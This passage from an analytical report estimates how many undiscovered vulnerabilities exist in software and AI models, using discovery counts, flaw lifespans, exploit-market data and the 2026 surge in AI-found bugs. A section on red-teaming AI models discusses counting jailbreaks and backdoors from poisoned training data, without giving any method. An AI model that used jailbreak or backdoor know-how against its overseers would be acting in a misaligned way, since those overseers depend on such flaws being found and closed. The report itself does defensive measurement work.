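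A policy change at ZDI probably accounts for much of this. On 4 August 2010 it gave vendors six months to fix each flaw, after which it would publish. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, found that 172 flaws were waiting on that day, with a mean age of 183 days and a maximum of 1,170, or about 31,000 flaw-days of waiting in total. Two weeks after the deadline, ZDI had published all 172, 29 of them without a patch. Flaws that had been waiting for years therefore raised the mean for 2010 to 2012, although much of their waiting had happened earlier.

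Frei's wording allows another explanation. His table gives 152 for all vendors, but his closing discussion applies it to the 19 vendors whose flaws the programmes bought most often. If the closing discussion is right, the 1,026 published flaws cover more vendors than the 152 held, and we should not expect the two figures to match. The five-vendor figures don't have this ambiguity and agree better.

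The 2011 paper also gives a rough comparison for a single day. ZDI published 473 flaws in the 540 days to 30 April 2011, with a mean life of 197 days, which implies a stock of 173. The count on 4 August 2010 was 172. The close match is partly luck, since the period includes the clearing of the queue. Even insiders can misjudge the size of such a queue. When ZDI announced the deadline, its manager said around 120 reported flaws remained unfixed, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*.

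Frei's 152 is much smaller than the 2,500 for 2006 mainly because it covers only what two buyers held. McQueen and colleagues applied the lifespans of the buyers' flaws to every announced flaw. The same can be done roughly for Frei's five vendors. Over ten years, the two programmes supplied about 11% of those vendors' published flaws, judging by the shares he lists for each. If the other 89% stayed secret for as long, the average of 58 would become about 530.

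### Eighty-five exploits on any day

Frei's brief also estimates the number of secret flaws held by companies that sell exploits, which are programs or instructions for attacking a flaw. These companies have no reason to tell the vendor about the flaws. He used price lists, brochures and published demonstrations to estimate that four of them produce 25, 60, at least 9 and at least 7 exploits a year, or about 100 in total. He assumed that each exploit stays private for 312 days, so by Little's law the four companies hold about 85 (100 × 312 / 365) at any time.

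The duration comes from research on a different event. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras searched data from the security company Symantec for attacks that had used a flaw before its public disclosure. They found 18, which lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*. They counted from the first attack, but the count for a seller's exploit starts when it is ready, which may be months before a customer uses it, and some exploits may never be used in an attack. The rate and the duration therefore refer to different states, while Little's law requires them to refer to the same one. The true stock could be well above or below 85, and other data give very different durations, such as the mean window of 34 days in *Zero Day Attacks* (2026).

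Frei extended the method to governments. The US National Security Agency had a reported budget of $25 million for buying exploits in 2013. At $40,000 to $250,000 each, that would buy 100 to 625 exploits a year, from which he calculated a stock of 86 to 541. He notes that the market would have to be able to supply that many. His upper figure matches a 360-day year. A 365-day year gives 534, but this difference is trivial compared with the sixfold range in price.

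### Secrecy is not ignorance

All 2,500 flaws in the estimate for 2006 had already been discovered, because the estimate counted each one only from when its vendor learned of it. Most of Frei's 152 had probably been discovered too, since both programmes pass the flaws they buy to the vendor. These estimates measure how long the public waits to learn of flaws that someone has already found.

The 4,500 includes some undiscovered flaws, because those 15 lifespans began at discovery. Subtracting 132 days from 256 leaves 124 days, which at 18.1 flaws a day suggests about 2,250 flaws known to a finder but not to the vendor. However, the two means come from different samples, one of only 15 flaws. Frei's 85 exploits are the closest of these figures to a count of undiscovered flaws, but they are based on brochures and a duration borrowed from another source.

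Organisations that report flaws can count the ones awaiting publication or repair. Zero Day Initiative's *Upcoming Advisories*, an undated web page, listed 697 flaws that vendors knew about but the public did not. Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude AI models to search other people's software for flaws. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws had been patched, so about 4,460 may still be unfixed. Its models had found more flaws than it had reported, because people must review each finding first. For the software's maintainers, these unreported flaws are still undiscovered unless someone else has reported them.

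Neither McQueen and colleagues nor Frei tries to count flaws that nobody knows about. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computing to argue that there may be a practically unlimited number of them. If he is right, the number of flaws announced would not reveal how many remain. He therefore recommends spreading patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, alongside good engineering to reduce flaws.

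Flaws that nobody announces are also missing. A vendor may find one and fix it silently in a new release, as Frei describes, or an attacker may keep one secret until the software goes out of use. Even announced flaws can be missing from the database. According to jericho.blog, a commercial catalogue called VulnDB lists over 116,000 flaws that lack the standard CVE identifier. According to the same post, an estimated 4,000 or more of the identifiers assigned in 2025 do not represent distinct flaws, which would make the count too high.

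Both studies count each flaw once, however many machines it affects. McQueen and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that every user installs a patch as soon as the vendor releases it, so their figures omit flaws that remain on unpatched machines. Frei excludes flaws in online services such as Facebook and Google, which are ordinary software's closest equivalent to hosted AI models.

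## Why the discovery rate is not the rate at which flaws appear

Because nobody can count flaws as they enter the stock, an obvious shortcut is to put the discovery rate into the steady-state formulas instead of the introduction rate. McQueen and colleagues made a similar substitution when they used the announcement rate for secret flaws. For undiscovered flaws, where discovery means that the developer learns of the flaw, the shortcut has four premises:

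1. The stock is constant, so as many flaws leave it as enter it.
2. A flaw leaves the stock only through discovery.
3. People search equally hard from year to year.
4. Every discovery goes on record.

If all four premises hold, the number of discoveries recorded in a year equals the number of new flaws that year, and multiplying it by the mean time that flaws stay undiscovered gives the stock of undiscovered flaws. The premise about effort matters because a change in effort changes both the stock and how long flaws stay undiscovered, so a duration from earlier years no longer applies.

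### Doubling the search

Suppose a group of programs contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and a flaw lasts two years on average before researchers find it. Developers add 500 flaws a year and researchers find 500. Multiplying 500 flaws a year by two years gives the correct total of 1,000.

Researchers then double their effort, which doubles each flaw's chance of discovery in any month, while developers keep adding 500 flaws a year. Discoveries jump to 1,000 a year. An estimator who still assumes that flaws go undiscovered for two years on average now gets a stock of 2,000. The true stock is 1,000 and falling, because researchers are finding flaws twice as fast as developers add them. It eventually settles at 500.

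| Period | Discoveries in the year | Discoveries × 2 years | True stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First year after | 816 | 1,632 | 684 |
| Second year after | 616 | 1,232 | 568 |
| Third year after | 543 | 1,086 | 525 |
| Long run | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The first year's total is 816 rather than 1,000 because the stock shrinks during the year. The estimate rises while the stock falls. If researchers had halved their effort instead, discoveries would have dropped to 250 a year and the estimate to 500, while the true stock would have climbed towards 2,000.

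In the long run, discoveries return to 500 a year whatever the effort, because researchers cannot keep finding more flaws than developers add. A steady count of 500 is therefore compatible with a stock of 500, 1,000 or 2,000, depending on the duration. If we knew that the new duration was one year, we could multiply it by the 816 discoveries in the first year to get 816, the average stock during that year. We can estimate the stock from the discovery count if we know each flaw's chance of discovery, which depends on effort.

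### A pool that refills

The doubled-effort example is a simple case of a model by Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*. Older models of vulnerability discovery usually assume that a program starts with a fixed number of flaws, which searching gradually uses up. Faghani argues that this suits stable software but not systems whose operators keep installing new code. His pool of hidden flaws refills:

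change in stock = introductions − discoveries − removals without discovery

Developers remove flaws without discovering them when they rewrite code, simplify a system or shut it down. Discoveries equal the stock multiplied by a search intensity, which depends on the effort, the quality of the search, how much of the system attackers can reach, and a multiplier for help from AI. If introductions stop, the pool eventually empties. If they continue, the stock settles where

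stock = (introductions − removals) / search intensity

The shortcut assumes that flaws leave the stock only when researchers discover them, but some are removed undiscovered. Suppose 500 flaws enter each year and last two years on average, but researchers find only 300 of them and the other 200 disappear in rewrites. The stock is 1,000, while the shortcut gives 300 × 2 = 600. Many flaws in AI models could disappear undiscovered because developers replace versions often. In the earlier example, versions ran for 180 days and researchers needed 200 days on average to find a flaw. About 41% of the flaws in those versions would go out of use before anyone found them, and a count of discoveries would miss them.

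In Faghani's model, valid discoveries also join a queue that staff can clear only at a limited speed. If the staff in the doubled-effort example can fix 600 flaws a year, they keep up with 500 but not with 1,000. Over the first 19 months, the backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows to about 240 while the stock of undiscovered flaws shrinks. The backlog takes about five years to clear.

The balance equation is true by definition, but the numerical results need evidence. Faghani simulated networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps with parameter values that he had not calibrated on real organisations, and he describes the results as a qualitative check on the model's behaviour. He suggests that a company could estimate its introduction rate from how often it releases software, how often its dependencies change, and how many defects were found in earlier releases. But the number of defects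 found is a count of discoveries, so using it brings back the problem of inferring how many flaws exist from how many have been found. The model also gives every flaw in a system the same chance of discovery, although some flaws are much harder to find than others.

### Searches that get harder

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use a model in which testers find the easy flaws first. The discovery rate falls with the time t spent searching:

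R = C × t^(−α)

C is roughly the initial discovery rate, and α measures how quickly discoveries become harder. If α is greater than 1, the total number of discoveries approaches a limit. If α is less than 1, the total keeps growing for as long as the search continues.

They report an α of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to software until something breaks, and about 0.4 for the people in a bug bounty programme, where a company pays outsiders to report bugs. For the people, they put C at about 6 when t is in weeks, so the formula gives 10 discoveries in the first week, about 107 in the first year and about 426 in the first ten years. Their figures for a fuzzer testing FFmpeg, a video program, match an α of 3, at which the fuzzer would find about 43 bugs in total, however long it ran.

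The bounty curve shows that the discovery rate can differ from the rate at which flaws appear. It describes flaws that were already in the software at release, so none are introduced afterwards, yet people are still finding about one every two weeks after ten years. It is also a mistake to conclude that no flaws remain when discoveries stop. A fuzzer that has stopped finding flaws has exhausted only the ones it can find, and people may still find many more.

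Lohn and Jackson also point out that a large C can mean that the software has many flaws or that the testers are good, and discovery counts alone don't show which. Dividing discoveries by attempts would be misleading. With α at 0.4, doubling the attempts multiplies the discoveries by only about 1.5, so the software would look safer the longer people tested it. An analyst with a full record of attempts could fit α and forecast the next year's discoveries, but could not get the stock this way, because a curve with α below 1 has no final total. Lohn and Jackson accept that real software cannot contain infinitely many flaws, but in 2022 they saw no sign that human testers were approaching the limit.

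### Whether the supply runs out

Spring's case for a practically unlimited supply of flaws starts from the halting problem. Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Spring argues that a general method for listing all of a program's insecure states would also solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Real computers have finite memory, but he calculates that a program using 3.5 gigabytes has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states. Cryptographers already consider 10^77 possibilities too many to search.

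The argument shows that nobody can check every state, but not that a particular program has many flaws, since nearly all of those states could be harmless. If Spring is right about the supply, the average time a flaw stays undiscovered is infinite, so Little's law gives no finite number of undiscovered flaws. An estimator would have to choose a narrower target, such as the flaws that a competent team could find in 1,000 hours.

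Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, takes the opposite view. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, he said the browser's defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

The best historical evidence that a stock can shrink comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied fifteen versions over seven and a half years. It found that 61% of the lines in OpenBSD's code at the time dated from before the first version studied, as did 62% of the reported flaws. It also found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting those old flaws less and less often. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) covered OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. It found that both became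 less vulnerable with time, although their developers were not necessarily writing more secure code. This is what the refilling pool predicts when people remove old flaws faster than developers add new ones.

A declining number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes become rarer as flaws run out, using 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the related program Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. If both halve, the counts alone are not enough to tell whether the project is running out of flaws or of volunteers. Rescorla's earlier *Is finding security holes a good idea?* concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in any given piece of software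 over long periods. The OpenBSD result is evidence that one carefully maintained system was running low on old flaws, but it gives no estimate of how many remained.

Ozment and Schechter also counted between 0 and 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of code that each version added or changed, and noted that these figures would rise as people reported more flaws. The newest code has been searched the least, so it can appear to have fewer flaws than it has.

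The age of newly found flaws may be a better guide to how many remain than their number. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, proposes in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that if tools were close to finding everything, developers would soon be fixing only recently introduced flaws. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), he put the median age of curl's flaws at about six years, after several years at around seven, and thought it too early to call this a trend. More searching does not automatically lower the median age, so the test is more robust than a count. But the median would also fall if developers began writing worse code, so age needs to be read alongside the number of old flaws that people still find.

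### The search effort of 2026

AI models gave software researchers an unusually large increase in search capacity in 2026, so the year is a good test of the premise of constant effort. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews AI's ability to find and fix vulnerabilities, reports 39,638 new CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Developers surely did not start writing flaws four times as fast within nine months, and many of the flaws were old. Among severe bugs of known age, researchers found those at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025.

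By Stenberg's test, the supply of old flaws was not close to running out. Lbath and colleagues also see "no sign of exhaustion so far", though outside the Linux kernel they had the flaw's age for only 2 to 3% of records.

Firefox is a clearer case because the same organisation searched the same product twice. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. A later search with an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Nearly all of the additional flaws must have been there during the first search. Multiplying each count by the same duration would suggest that the stock of undiscovered flaws had grown twelvefold, even though Mozilla had just removed 271 flaws from it.

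The closest thing to an experiment is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview from early 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared thirteen of these companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. The thirteen companies' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms.

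The programme also changed where people without access worked. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the participating companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Discoveries in those other products therefore rose partly because the researchers had changed targets, and someone estimating from one of these products alone would wrongly conclude that its stock of flaws had grown.

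Mosk acknowledges that he observes disclosures, not the stock of flaws. Some of his results look like evidence that the stock shrank. For example, the share of participating companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall may reflect the larger number of disclosures.

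AI's contribution to the 2026 surge is harder to estimate. Records that name an AI system as finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which is under 3% of the total. Lbath and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because most records name no tool. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates an earlier acceleration to October 2022, before AI could have caused it, and finds a recent acceleration at only 24 of the 100 organisations that issue the most CVE identifiers.

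Human effort grew as well. Among records that name a finder, Lbath and colleagues counted 2.6 times as many distinct finders as a year earlier but only 2.1 times as many records, so each finder reported slightly fewer flaws on average. Search effort was far from constant, and for estimating a stock, the size of that change matters more than whether AI or more people caused it.

### Discoveries without a record

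Not every discovery goes on record, so the counts are also incomplete. By July 2026, Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings by its models, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Its public ledger listed 1,611 of them, and 126 had published CVE records. Some of the findings were probably false alarms or duplicates, and others were waiting for review or repair, but even if only a tenth were real, the CVE records would cover only about one in eighteen of the real flaws.

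Publishing a record takes human work. Empirical Security describes issuers arguing over whether a report deserves an identifier and whether they have the staff to handle it. When discoveries exceed that capacity, the publication rate measures how fast the issuers work. When issuers later clear the backlog, discoveries seem to rise after they have stopped rising.

National rules also affect the count. China requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Mosk counted 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products over a year, and 122 of them appeared only in China's national database. An estimator could scale the count up if issuers recorded the same fraction of discoveries every year, but in 2026 that fraction probably fell for AI findings, while the number of discoveries rose.

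### Red-teaming AI models

In red-teaming, people or other AI models attack a model to find its flaws. Compared with ordinary software, each of the four premises looks weaker when a developer estimates the number of undiscovered jailbreaks from the number its red team finds each month.

The number of undiscovered flaws is unlikely to be constant because each new version replaces the whole set. Flaws also disappear undiscovered when a version goes out of use or when a safeguard against one jailbreak happens to block others. There also seems to be no general register of jailbreaks with the coverage of the CVE system, so many discoveries are known only to the person who made them or the company that received the report.

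Effort is probably the largest gap, because developers rarely publish how many hours or attempts a red team needed. In an invented example, a team finds 30 jailbreaks in version A in 100 hours and 45 in version B in 400 hours. Version B looks 50% worse by raw count but more than 60% better per hour. If jailbreaks followed the same curve as bug bounties, 400 hours on version A would have turned up about 69, so version B would be about a third better.

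The last answer is also unreliable, because its α of 0.4 comes from people testing ordinary software, and there appears to be no published value for jailbreaks. Choosing between the three answers requires numbers that a reader of the developer's report would not have. Even the number of testing hours would not be enough if a different team had tested each version, because a better team raises C just as a larger stock of flaws does.

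The discovery rate also depends on timing. On the bounty curve, testers find ten flaws in the first week and about five in the second, though the software has barely changed. If red teams behave similarly, a developer who releases versions more often will record more discoveries, because each release restarts the search for easy flaws. If red-teamers leave older versions for the newest models, as bounty hunters left the Glasswing companies' code, discoveries in the older versions will drop while their flaws remain.

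Spring's argument applies better to jailbreaks than to backdoors. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^80 possible inputs of sixteen tokens, more than anyone could search. Spring also defines a vulnerability relative to a security policy, which can differ between organisations running the same software. An answer about lethal drug doses may count as a jailbreak on a homework service and as normal behaviour on a service for pharmacists, so the number of vulnerabilities can change without any change to the weights.

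Spring explicitly leaves out flaws inserted on purpose, such as backdoors. The number of backdoors is finite, and each entered a model on a particular date, even if only the attacker knows it, so their introduction rate is at least well defined. For jailbreaks, the rate depends on how the estimator groups the inputs, what the policy forbids and how long the testers are willing to search.

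## How long a flaw lasts, and whether that time is stable

Estimating the number of undiscovered flaws from discovery counts requires knowing how long flaws last. For ordinary software, published durations range from a few weeks to seven years, largely because researchers measure between different events. Almost no measurements exist for AI models, so this section has to rely on software data to show which parts of a flaw's life are long and how an average can mislead.

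A flaw lasts for the time it takes to discover it, develop a fix and install that fix, unless the version is retired first. Of these, only discovery time and retirement affect the number of undiscovered flaws.

### Flaws that a private group kept secret

The longest published lifespans come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The report uses records from a private group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. Governments use many of the group's products. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 as too sensitive.

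Three analysts took each flaw's discovery date from the group's files, then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching the web and vulnerability databases for signs that an outsider had made it public. Only 61% of the entries had good enough dates, which left 127 exploits for the analysis.

The flaws stayed secret for a mean of 6.9 years after the group discovered them. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter were still secret after 9.5 years. If a flaw's chance of becoming public were the same every month, lifespans would follow an exponential distribution. With the same mean, a quarter of the flaws would then become public within 2.0 years, and a quarter would still be secret after 9.6 years. The real flaws fit this distribution closely at the long end, but somewhat more of them became public early. Ablon and Bogart write that an exploit is likely to last between 5.39 and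 8.84 years. That range must describe the uncertainty in the mean, because only about 18% of lifespans in the exponential distribution fall inside it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* also reports how often outsiders found the same flaws. At the end of each year, the share of the group's stockpile that others had published was counted, those flaws were removed, and the count began again. The median share was 5.7% a year. It was 0.87% with 90-day intervals and 40% with the whole 14 years as one interval. If flaws became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% would become public each year, more than twice the measured median. The method may explain much of this gap, because a median ignores a few years with heavy losses, and flaws that the group found in December had hardly any time to become public by the end of the year.

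6.9 years is probably too short for estimating undiscovered flaws, because it counts from when BUSBY found each flaw and leaves out the time the flaw had already spent in the software. The sample is also unusual because it contains flaws that skilled people judged worth exploiting. The roughly 4% that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Ablon warns in conference slides of the same title that the results apply only to similar datasets.

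### Flaws in open-source code

Open-source projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime from the date it entered the code. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) did this for 5,914 flaws in 11 projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Finding the exact change that introduced a particular flaw is difficult, but they argued that a rule of thumb applied to the code of each fix can give a good estimate of the average lifetime across many flaws. They checked the rule against 1,171 flaws whose origins people had traced by hand.

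The mean time from introduction to fix was about four years overall, about two for the browser Chromium and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. Within a project, lifetimes did not differ significantly by type of flaw. An exponential distribution fitted the lifetimes well, which suggests that an old flaw is about as likely to be found next month as a new one. However, the data include only flaws that somebody eventually found, so any that are very hard to find would be missing.

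Estimates of how long a flaw lasts depend heavily on the method. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) dates the introduction of 549 Android flaws in two ways and gets a mean lifetime of 883 days by the minimum estimate and 1,350 days by the maximum. By Little's law, using the maximum instead of the minimum would raise the estimated stock of flaws by about half. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) uses a benchmark median of 438 days from a 2017 study by Li and Paxson. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe that study's figures as lower bounds and report far longer lifetimes.

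GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that flaws take about four years to detect, but warned that its method probably overstates the time. It concluded that if developers introduce flaws at a constant rate, discovery must lag well behind introduction. The delay alone doesn't show this, because if flaws stop being undiscovered only when someone finds them, discoveries lag behind introductions only while the number of undiscovered flaws is growing, however long each flaw takes to detect.

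### Flaws that are missing from the average

Alexopoulos and colleagues could measure only flaws that people had already fixed. The flaws still hidden are likely to include the longest-lived, so leaving them out shortens the average. Suppose a group finds five flaws. One becomes public after one year and another after three, and the rest are still secret after two, four and five years. The two that became public stayed secret for an average of two years. If the time a flaw stays secret follows an exponential distribution, the best estimate of the average is the total time observed for all five flaws divided by the number that became public, which is 15 / 2 = 7.5 years.

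Ablon and Bogart avoided this problem with the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method from medical research that counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. In the example, four of five flaws survive the first ending. One of those four drops out of observation after two years, so three are still under observation at the second ending, at three years, and two of them survive it. The estimated share of flaws that last beyond three years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.

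This problem is worse for a young project, because nobody can find a ten-year-old flaw in five-year-old code. Suppose developers add flaws at a steady rate from a project's first day, and flaws take an average of six years to find.

| Age of project | Mean age of flaws found at that time |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 3.7 years |
| 20 years | 5.3 years |

The observed mean more than doubles even though the true mean never changes. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the flaws fixed each year were getting older, and they link this to the growing age of the code. The trend is therefore weak evidence that new flaws will last longer than old ones did.

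### Flaws that a snapshot catches too often

A survey of the flaws present on one day errs in the opposite direction, because long-lived flaws make up more of the stock than of the arrivals. To find the average life of the flaws caught, one weights each lifespan x by x itself, which gives the mean of x² divided by the mean of x. This equals

mean in a snapshot = D + variance / D

where D is the mean over flaws as they enter and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. With the mean of 131.8 days and standard deviation of 136.8 that McQueen and colleagues measured, a snapshot would show a mean life of 131.8 + 142.0, or about 274 days, and using that number as D would double the stock.

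Surveyors usually know how old a flaw is, not how long it will last. On average, a snapshot catches a flaw halfway through its life, so the mean age would be about 137 days. If durations are exponentially distributed, the mean age in a snapshot equals the mean duration D, because the snapshot's bias toward long-lived flaws offsets the shortfall from measuring age instead of duration. If every flaw lasts equally long, the mean age is only half of D, so treating ages as durations would halve the estimated stock.

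BUSBY's collection is somewhat biased in this way too. Its researchers could find only flaws that were still in the software when they looked, and long-lived flaws were more likely to still be there.

### From report to installed fix

The time between a report and its fix is much shorter and better documented. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. The median for their latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter contained only 28 cases.

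This steadiness probably reflects the programme's rule that vendors have 120 days to fix a flaw, since the median sits just under that deadline. In the programme's earlier years, when it had other deadlines or none, McQueen and colleagues saw signs of lifespans changing within two years. Even when the median is steady, a few very slow repairs can raise the mean.

Flaws are fixed faster in Chrome, whose developer controls both the code and the updates. The median time to fix a flaw reported from outside the company was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days to fix. Those reports may have been clearer or easier to act on, so this doesn't show that AI shortens repairs in general.

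Both series describe reports that ended in a fix. In other programmes, many reports never do, or have not yet. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for flaws. For Patch the Planet, which sends reports to outside maintainers in bulk, the figure was 506 of 2,118. A median time to fix based on those 506 would leave out three quarters of the reports, including all the slowest. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 3,094 flaws, in which over a quarter were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure.

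A released fix protects only the people who install it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), which studies encryption libraries, therefore treats the time between the flawed release and the patch release as a lower bound on how long attackers can use a flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that a patch for ordinary programs in large organisations can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. They also cite measurements in which silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days.

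When a rewrite removes an undiscovered flaw from software, the flaw still works against older releases, as Ablon and Bogart point out. They call other flaws "immortal" because the vendor has stopped maintaining the product and will never fix them. How soon a new release replaces an old one depends on the product. A RAND cost study found that mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days.

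### A duration that changes while the record stands still

Lbath and colleagues conclude that the time from report to fix has not shifted noticeably. Their conclusion doesn't cover the time to discovery, which depends on how hard people search, and people searched much harder in 2026. At first, the ages of newly found flaws don't reliably show how the time to discovery has changed.

In the doubled-effort example, flaws waited two years on average until researchers doubled their search, and new flaws then wait one year on average. But researchers are also finding older flaws that built up before the change, so the flaws they find on the day of the change are two years old on average. That average falls to 1.8 years after one year and 1.5 after two. An analyst who estimates the duration from recent discoveries would therefore be well above the true value for several years.

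If the new tools are especially good at finding old flaws, the mean age of discovered flaws rises even while the expected time to find each flaw falls. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Among the records for which Lbath and colleagues could date the flaw, the share that were both severe and at least ten years old rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The more likely cause is that people are finding more old flaws, not that flaws now last longer.

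### How long a model version stays in use

No AI developer appears to publish report-to-fix times for its hosted models that are comparable to Chrome's. Chrome is probably the nearest software equivalent, since one company can change what every user runs. But repairing a model may mean retraining it, and the developer may put a filter in front of the flaw long before then. A developer publishing report-to-fix times would need to state whether they end when the filter is added or when the model is repaired.

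How long a model version stays in service is easier to find, because developers announce it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled it to leave ChatGPT in October, but kept it in the API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. The same weights can therefore stay in service six months for one group of users and much longer for another.

How much this matters depends on how long a flaw takes to find. If every version is in use for a time L, and researchers have the same chance of finding a flaw each month and would take F on average to find it, then the flaw stays undiscovered in use for an average of F × (1 − exp(−L/F)). No measured values of F exist for AI models, so for illustration the table uses the open-source mean of four years, the BUSBY mean of 6.9 years, and six months for a flaw that is easy to find.

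| Mean time to find a flaw (F) | Version's service life (L) | Share found before retirement | Mean undiscovered time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 63% | 3.8 months |
| 4 years | 6 months | 12% | 5.6 months |
| 6.9 years | 6 months | 7% | 5.8 months |
| 6 months | 3 years | nearly 100% | 6.0 months |
| 4 years | 3 years | 53% | 25 months |
| 6.9 years | 3 years | 35% | 29 months |

If a version runs for six months, a hard-to-find flaw stays undiscovered for close to six months on average, whether it would take four years to find or seven, because the version is nearly always retired first. An estimator would then need little information about discovery times, and most of the uncertainty would lie in how many versions ship with a flaw. However, discovery counts would miss about nine flaws in ten. Discovery time matters more for a version that runs three years.

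A flaw may also outlast the version it was found in, returning in the next version if the developer trains it on the same poisoned data. A count of flawed versions captures this in the share of versions that ship with a flaw, which rises when flaws carry over. A count of distinct attacks has to measure each attack's duration across versions, so that duration can be much longer than any one version's service life.

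Announcing the retirement of an open-weight model does not stop people from using the copies they already have. An undiscovered flaw in those copies therefore remains for the full F, which might be years, whereas the same flaw in a hosted model would disappear when its version is retired after a few months. Even after discovery, the flaw stays in each copy until its operator acts.

A small share of neglected copies can account for most of the average time a flaw stays in use. Suppose 90% of operators replace a flawed open-weight model within three months on average, while 10% run it for five years. The mean time to replacement is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 months, and the slowest 10% of operators account for 69% of the flawed copies running on a typical day. If some copies never go out of use, the mean is infinite, and the number of flawed copies keeps rising for as long as new ones appear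 instead of reaching a steady state.

### What growth does to the estimate

All the steady-state formulas assume that flaws enter at a constant rate. The general method, which Brinks and Landwehr write out for chronic diseases, multiplies the new cases from each past moment by the share still ill today and adds the results. The same sum works for a growing population of flawed deployments.

Suppose the number of new flawed deployments doubles every six months, a flaw lasts six months on average, and durations follow an exponential distribution. Discovery is the only way out, and it removes the flaw. Let i be the number that appear this month, D the mean duration and g the growth rate, which is ln 2 / 6 = 0.116 a month. The number that appeared a months ago was i × exp(−g × a), and the share of those still present is exp(−a / D). Adding up over all past months gives

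stock = i / (g + 1/D) = (i × D) / (1 + g × D)

Here g × D is ln 2, or 0.693, so multiplying introductions by the true mean duration (i × D) overestimates the stock by 69%. This happens because flaws that have been present for months entered when introductions were less frequent than they are now.

Working from discoveries fails the other way. In an exponential distribution, a fraction 1/D of the stock leaves each month, so discoveries are stock / D. The flaws found today include too many young ones, because there are more recent flaws than old ones to find. Their ages follow the product of the two exponentials above, whose mean is D / (1 + g × D), or 3.5 months instead of six. Discoveries times this observed mean is

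(stock / D) × D / (1 + g × D) = stock / (1 + g × D)

which is 59% of the real stock, or 41% too low.

With 100 new flawed deployments this month, the true stock is 354. Introductions times six months gives 600, and the month's 59 discoveries times the observed 3.5 months gives 209. Multiplying discoveries by the true six months, or introductions by the observed 3.5, would give the right answer, but only because the durations are exponentially distributed. If every flaw lasted exactly six months, the stock would be 433, while introductions times duration would still give 600 and discoveries times duration would give 300. The spread of durations affects the stock when introductions are growing, but not in a steady state.

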